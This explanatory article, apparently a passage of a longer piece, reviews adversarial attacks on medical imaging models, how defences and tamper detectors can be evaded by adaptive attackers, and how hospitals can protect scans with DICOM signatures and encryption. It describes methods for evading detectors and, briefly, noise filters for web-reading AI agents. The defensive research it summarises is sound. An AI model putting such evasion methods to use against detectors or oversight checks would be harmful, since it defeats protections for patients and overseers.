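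Randomised smoothing does come with a guarantee. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a large enough majority of the copies get that answer, it can be proved that no perturbation below a certain size would change the result, whoever designed it. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, combine smoothing with adversarial training in a model that answers questions about medical images. They measured 84.45% accuracy under attack, an improvement of 59 points. The guarantee is separate from this score and covers perturbations up to a given L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image changes by just 1/255, the L2 size is 224/255, or about 0.88, so a guarantee has to cover that size to rule out even a very faint perturbation spread over the whole image.

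Limits on pixel changes make tests comparable, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow them. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a generative model to make changes that look clinically plausible, and warns that defences designed for pixel noise may be inadequate against them.

### The workshop version

The paper appeared again at HealthSec, a workshop on healthcare cybersecurity held in Salt Lake City on 14 October 2024, and the Association for Computing Machinery published it that November. In the new abstract, Levy and colleagues call the work a "qualitative study" and change their description of the defences from "state of the art", used in the 2022 abstract, to "advanced". "Qualitative" suits the evidence well, because the experiments show more clearly that the attacks work than how much protection each defence loses. Levy and colleagues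 also repeat the inaccurate claim that no earlier study considered an informed attacker.

The paper is also listed in HealthSec's *Cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026), a Springer volume of 16 papers chosen from 28 submissions. The paper listed just before it proposes a better defence for models that classify lung nodules.

### Adaptive testing since 2022

Outside medicine, researchers who build detectors now often treat adaptive testing as a requirement. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, and *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

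Medical work is less consistent. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a defence that runs while the model is in use. Under attack, it raised the accuracy of BioMedCLIP, a medical model, from almost zero to 34%. The attacker had access to the model's weights and gradients but not to the defence, so the result is comparable to the "original attack" scores in the table above.

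*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI* did include an adaptive attacker, though it studies a different threat, in which some of the hospitals training a shared model send in corrupted updates. When the attacker designed the updates to evade the detector, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 57.9% to 33.1%. The shared model's accuracy stayed at about 64% because the system also gives less weight to contributors it rates as untrustworthy. The study describes this as a stress test with one kind of adaptive attack, not a full evaluation.

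### A noise test from October 2026

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to a scan and checks how far the model's prediction moves. The noise is meant to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, so that the prediction swings back towards the true diagnosis, while a clean scan's prediction barely changes. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median, and raises an alarm if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean scans. Across three models, three sets of images and four attacks, it caught 94.8% of adversarial samples on average, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean scans.

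Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska refer to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method, but they did not try one. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to make. All four attacks they tested targeted only the classifier. Yet they criticise a rival detector, which measures distances between features much as MGM does, for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They cite CT-GAN but not the 2022 paper on defences.

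They also stopped the iterative attacks as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which can leave a sample barely past the decision threshold. The logistic curve that converts the model's raw score into a prediction is steepest there. If noise lowers the raw score by 1, a prediction of 50% drops to 27%, but one of 99.3% drops only to 98.2%. An attacker who continues after the flip might therefore hide much of the change in prediction that the detector looks for. Whether this works on a real scan depends on how much noise disturbs the stronger perturbation, which is easy to test.

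The average also leaves out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and scans the model misread before any attack. For one model on chest X-rays, detection was 99.1% with these cases excluded and 86.1% with every scan counted. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible because they do no harm, but the higher figure applies only to a selected group of scans.

A very similar idea had already failed. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also added noise and measured how the model's scores changed, and reported 99% detection with under 1% false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues found that the test caught the usual attacks because they produce samples that are either barely misclassified, and so unstable under noise, or classified with far more confidence than a normal image. Tramèr's team therefore altered each image until its raw scores matched those of a real image from another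 class, and the test caught only 17% of samples. When they also averaged the attack over noisy copies, the test caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently used much the same approach and cut detection to 2.2% or less, even with the detector set to allow 5% false alarms.

Those experiments used small everyday photographs, so they do not prove that the 2026 detector would fail on X-rays. They do undermine the argument that noise by itself makes an adaptive attack impractical. Roth and colleagues had themselves tried an attack that averaged over noise, but it had little success because they had not changed its goal to match. Noise also did poorly as a filter for AI agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that accuracy with added noise fell from 39.6% to 12.1%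 once the attacker took the noise into account.

### What a 3% false alarm rate means

Even if the detector worked exactly as reported, most of its alarms would be false. Nobody knows how many hospital scans are adversarial samples, but suppose it is one in 10,000. A million scans would then include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag 3% of the 999,900 clean scans, or about 30,000, which is roughly 316 false alarms for every correct one.

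A department that takes 500 scans a day would investigate about 15 false alarms daily and encounter a real attack about once every 20 days. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01% to bring false alarms down to one per real detection. MGM, set to flag 5% of clean scans, would produce even more false alarms.

Alarms are more likely to be correct if an intruder alters many scans at once, as in the ransom scheme. If one scan in ten were adversarial, a thousand scans would produce about 95 correct alarms and 27 false ones, and the sudden rise in alarms would itself be a warning. This assumes that the attacker has not adapted to the detector. If the perturbations get past it, the hospital still has to deal with the false alarms and gets almost no correct ones.

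## The case for securing the network and signing scans

Levy and colleagues argue that the five defences fail because none of them stops an attacker from computing a gradient through the model and the defence together. Nobody has a general way to prevent this. They describe researchers as "fighting fire with fire", because each new defence is another network or statistical model that an attacker can study in the same way.

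Their alternative depends on the fact that a hospital produces its own scans and handles them from the scanner to the reader. It can therefore keep intruders away from the files and check that nobody has changed them. Even a perfect perturbation does no harm unless the altered scan reaches the model and the model accepts it. Malware detectors and driverless cars, by contrast, have to accept input that an attacker made, since the attacker writes the file that a malware detector inspects and anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

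Mirsky made much the same case in *The Integrity of Medical AI*, published in May 2022, four months after the paper on defences. It argues that conventional security protects against both deepfakes and adversarial samples better than algorithms do. The argument makes sense because neither encryption nor a signature depends on what the attacker did to the image. Tordjman and colleagues, who tested radiologists on wholly generated X-rays, also recommend signatures.

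### Keeping intruders away from the scans

Much of the advice goes back to CT-GAN, in which Mirsky and colleagues told hospitals to encrypt the traffic between all the machines in a PACS, keep servers and anti-virus software up to date, and limit the server's exposure to the internet. After their break-in at one hospital, they asked its PACS software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, why the traffic was readable. The company replied that its hospitals did not enable encryption because "it is not common practice".

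Hospitals often keep old scanners, databases and web portals that do not support encryption, so newer machines have to send them unencrypted data. Some administrators also wrongly believed that a PACS with no direct internet connection did not need encryption.

Encryption protects a scan only while it is being sent. The server decrypts the file on arrival, and an intruder who controls the server can then change it. The advice therefore also covers updates and access to the machines.

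Levy and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that an attacker will not be able to reach the scans once a hospital has hardened its security. They call PACS networks "closed systems", but their own diagram of a typical hospital includes internet and Wi-Fi connections. Employees already have access, and Mirsky and colleagues cite a Verizon report that attributes 56% of attacks on healthcare organisations to insiders. Patients sometimes bring scans from elsewhere on a DVD, which gives someone planning insurance fraud a chance to alter the file before the hospital receives it. Better security makes all these attacks harder, but a hospital still needs a way to detect altered files.

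### How a signature exposes a changed pixel

A digital signature starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits. Changing one pixel of a scan by a single shade of grey changes about half of those bits, and the new hash has no visible relation to the old one.

The scanner holds a private key, and the hospital gives the matching public key to every workstation and model that reads scans. In RSA, the signature method in the current DICOM standard, both keys contain the same large number n, the product of two secret primes. The private key also contains a number d and the public key a number e. Leaving out the padding that real systems add, the scanner computes

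h = H(file), s = hᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and stores the signature s in the file. The reader's software hashes the file it received and checks whether the result equals sᵉ mod n.

In an example with small numbers, n = 33, d = 7, e = 3 and the hash of the scan is 4. The scanner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The workstation computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the scan's hash, so the software accepts the scan. If an intruder changes one pixel and the hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

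The intruder would need d to produce a valid signature for the altered scan. With n = 33, the intruder can easily factor n into 3 × 11 and work out d from the two primes. Real keys use numbers too large to factor by any publicly known method on present computers. The intruder could instead look for an altered scan with the same hash as the original, but with SHA-256 this would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

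The attack on the MGM detector succeeded because the attacker could move an altered scan closer to normal a little at a time. This approach does not work against a hash check, because a file almost identical to the original fails just as one with an added tumour does. Making the perturbation fainter therefore does not help the attacker.

DICOM image files can hold digital signatures. A scanner can add one when it creates the image, and the technician or physician who approves the image can add another, which ties the pixels to what that person saw. The second signature uses a personal certificate, which DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) suggests obtaining through a login or a smart card.

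The 2026c edition of DICOM still lets the signer use MD5 and SHA-1, old hash functions for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. This weakness could help someone who controls the file before the scanner signs it, because they could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash and swap them later. It does not help an intruder who finds a signed scan in the archive, because making a file that matches an existing hash is much harder and remains impractical even for these functions.

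In March 2026 DICOM's security working group discussed a replacement, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The draft would drop the old hash functions for new signatures, require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits and add signatures based on elliptic curves. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, and the draft leaves the choice of post-quantum signatures open. The Record reported in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026) that US officials had called for a faster switch, which affects DICOM signatures too.

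### Where the guarantee ends

Levy and colleagues write that signatures can "provably guarantee" that nobody has tampered with a scan. A valid signature shows only that the signed parts of the file have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. How much this helps depends on where the intruder is. The table assumes that the hospital has configured both protections properly and that the scanner's original signature reaches the reader.

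| Where the intruder changes the scan | Encrypted transfer | Scanner's signature, checked by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| On the scanner's workstation, before signing | No protection | No protection |
| On the cable to the server | Prevents the change | Exposes the change |
| In the server's archive | No protection | Exposes the change |
| In the viewing program's memory, after the check | No protection | No protection |

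The signature covers the two places where an intruder can reach the most scans with the least effort, including the cable that Mirsky and colleagues tapped. But malware on the scanner's workstation can alter an image before the scanner signs it, or steal the private key and sign forgeries elsewhere. A security chip can stop the key from being copied, though malware may still be able to get signatures from the chip.

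An intruder can also delete the signature. Even the draft by Zhang and colleagues, which lets a scanner sign every image, does not require it to sign any, so a missing signature does not by itself prove tampering. The hospital has to record which of its scanners sign and set its software to reject unsigned files from them. Old scanners that cannot sign need an exception, and an intruder could try to make a forged scan look as if it came from one of these. Mirsky and colleagues add that administrators should confirm that the certificates are valid and that the viewing software checks the signatures.

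Ordinary processing can invalidate a signature without altering the picture, for example when a PACS trims padding, writes a number in another form or divides compressed pixel data into different fragments. Under DICOM, systems that handle signatures should therefore validate them where possible, remove any that such changes may have broken and sign the verified data again before sending it on. The reader then relies on the server's key instead of the scanner's. An intruder who controls the server can sign an altered scan as readily as a real one, which removes the protection in the third row of the table. To keep that protection, the hospital has to preserve the scanner's signature along with the exact data it covers.

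Even a valid signature may not cover the patient's name. The draft's minimum list for a scanner's signature includes the pixels, equipment details and study identifiers, but not the patient's name or number. A manufacturer may sign more, but if it doesn't, someone could relabel one patient's scan as another's without invalidating the signature.

### Encryption and signatures in use

Encrypted DICOM connections have been available since 1999. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves describe the 3,627 servers that TrendAI found exposed to the internet in November and December 2025. Only five of them (0.14%) used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM. Almost all (99.56%) accepted connections addressed to a default name, which suggests that their administrators had not restricted which devices could connect. Of 526 installations of the viewer OsiriX, 321 ran a version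 from 2009.

These figures do not show how many hospitals encrypt their internal traffic. A server can use encryption on another port, as Huq and Alves acknowledge, and the sample contains only machines exposed to the internet, so it would miss hospitals that keep theirs off it. Security firms do describe a wider problem. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted* calls support among manufacturers and hospitals "surprisingly limited", though both MedCrypt and TrendAI sell security products. According to DHInsights, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which maintains the standard, replies that DICOM has offered secure connections for years and that manufacturers and health systems are responsible for using them. Both sides may be right, because secure connections are optional in DICOM and only protect those who turn them on.

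There is less evidence on signatures. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues wrote that some PACS suppliers offered them, but that they had never seen one in use. Levy and colleagues noted in 2022 that some scanners could create signatures, but this does not show that any hospital had turned the feature on. There seems to be no later count. The algorithms in the standard are old, which suggests that demand has been low. According to Zhang and colleagues, most certificate authorities no longer support the certificate format the standard requires.

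The update could cause problems for hospitals that did sign early. Under the draft, a product may support only the new signatures, so it could not verify the old ones. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open question. It matters because hospitals keep scans for years and may need to check one long after replacing the software that signed it.

### What the law requires

Zhang and colleagues give regulation as a reason for the update, naming the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the cybersecurity guidance of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both call for integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes, but leave much of the method to hospitals and manufacturers. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and lists integrity beside confidentiality. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic health information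 from improper alteration. The FDA regulates a PACS as a Class II medical device, as ComplexDiscovery's *NIST on Cybersecurity for the Healthcare Sector* notes, so its guidance, which consists of recommendations, applies to suppliers of PACS software as well as makers of scanners. None of these rules or recommendations prescribes DICOM signatures.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices, to have appropriate measures against adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. For AI in medical devices, this requirement was not due to apply before August 2027. The article covers prevention as well as detection, so a manufacturer could presumably cite a verified signature as one of its measures. It would be unfortunate if manufacturers met the requirement with the sort of defence that the 2022 paper showed could be broken.

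### Detecting fakes without a signature

A signature cannot help detect tampering in an unsigned scan. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues considered two other ways to detect it. One was a digital watermark, a hidden signal that tampering damages, which can show which part of the image has changed. They found no medical product that used one, perhaps because the signal adds noise that could interfere with diagnosis. They also tried looking for a camera's characteristic noise pattern, but this did not work on their altered CT scans without adaptation. A CT scanner computes its image from many X-ray measurements, and the computation changes the noise.

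Amit and Mirsky, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later helped to build a detector for tampered medical images. The detector, described in *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024), uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in small steps. To generate an image, such a model starts with pure noise and repeats the step many times. The detector instead treats the suspect image as a nearly finished output and runs one step on it. The score is the size of the change, ‖x − x̂‖, where x is the suspect image and x̂ is the result. Generated content tends to change more than real tissue, so a high score suggests tampering. The detector is unsupervised, meaning that it doesn't need examples of fakes to learn from.

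More denoising steps improved the detection of added tumours in CT up to a point, but in breast MRI, using more than one step made detection considerably worse. Breast tissue is dense with fine texture, and repeated denoising removes real detail along with the fake. Larger fake tumours were easier to detect in CT but slightly harder in MRI, where the generator had altered more of the surrounding image and left the detector less real tissue for comparison.

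Grabovski and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.9 for added tumours, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier unsupervised detector. For removed tumours, the figures are 0.96 and 0.91. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for MGM. The abstract of the October 2025 journal version gives the same averages.

The average AUC of 0.96 for removals appears to leave out the tumours removed by CT-GAN, on which the detector's AUC was about 0.55, barely better than chance. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, an average that included 0.55 would need about ten other almost perfect results to reach 0.96, and the study had far fewer sets of removals. Grabovski and colleagues say that their detector, like every other method they tried, struggles with CT-GAN removals. They explain that the noise CT-GAN adds hides traces of the tampering, and that healthy-looking tissue has no odd anatomy to detect instead.

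This is the worst case for the detector to fail on, because radiologists who knew about the attack also missed most of CT-GAN's removals. The detector also examines a patch around a suspicious area, which a person or another program has to choose first. Choosing it is harder when a tumour has been removed than when one has been added, because there is no visible tumour to mark the area.

Grabovski and colleagues did not follow the advice in the 2022 paper to test an adaptive attacker. That test was needed because the denoising step is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could include the detector's score in the loss and adjust the fake until the score fell. It is not known whether the fake would still convince a radiologist. Either way, CT-GAN's noise is a reason for caution, since Mirsky and colleagues added it in 2019 to hide blurring from radiologists, years before this detector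 existed.

Newer detectors have more varied fakes to learn from. Chen and colleagues assembled 30,000 real images, 30,000 with added lesions and 30,000 with lesions removed, made with ten image editors. Their detector must mark a suspicious region before classifying the image, so that a doctor can check its reasoning against the image. They also tested it on fakes from four editors left out of its training. That is a useful test of whether the detector copes with unfamiliar software, but those fakes were not designed to evade it.

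Detection and signatures mostly do different jobs, but they compete for the same hospital budget. For new scans from equipment that can sign, a signature is the better choice because it works however realistic the fake is and avoids a detector's many false alarms. A detector is more useful for scans from outside the hospital, images in insurance claims and research collections, and the years of unsigned scans already in storage. Signing those stored scans now would only reveal later changes. If an intruder altered a scan in 2019, a signature added in 2026 would certify the altered version.

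Signatures would have the greatest advantage over detectors in the ransom scheme, where the hospital does not know which scans the intruder has altered. A hospital with intact scanner signatures could check its whole archive automatically and list every file that had changed since signing. Without them, it could use a detector to decide which scans to examine first, but would have to check each suspect scan against a backup or rescan the patient.
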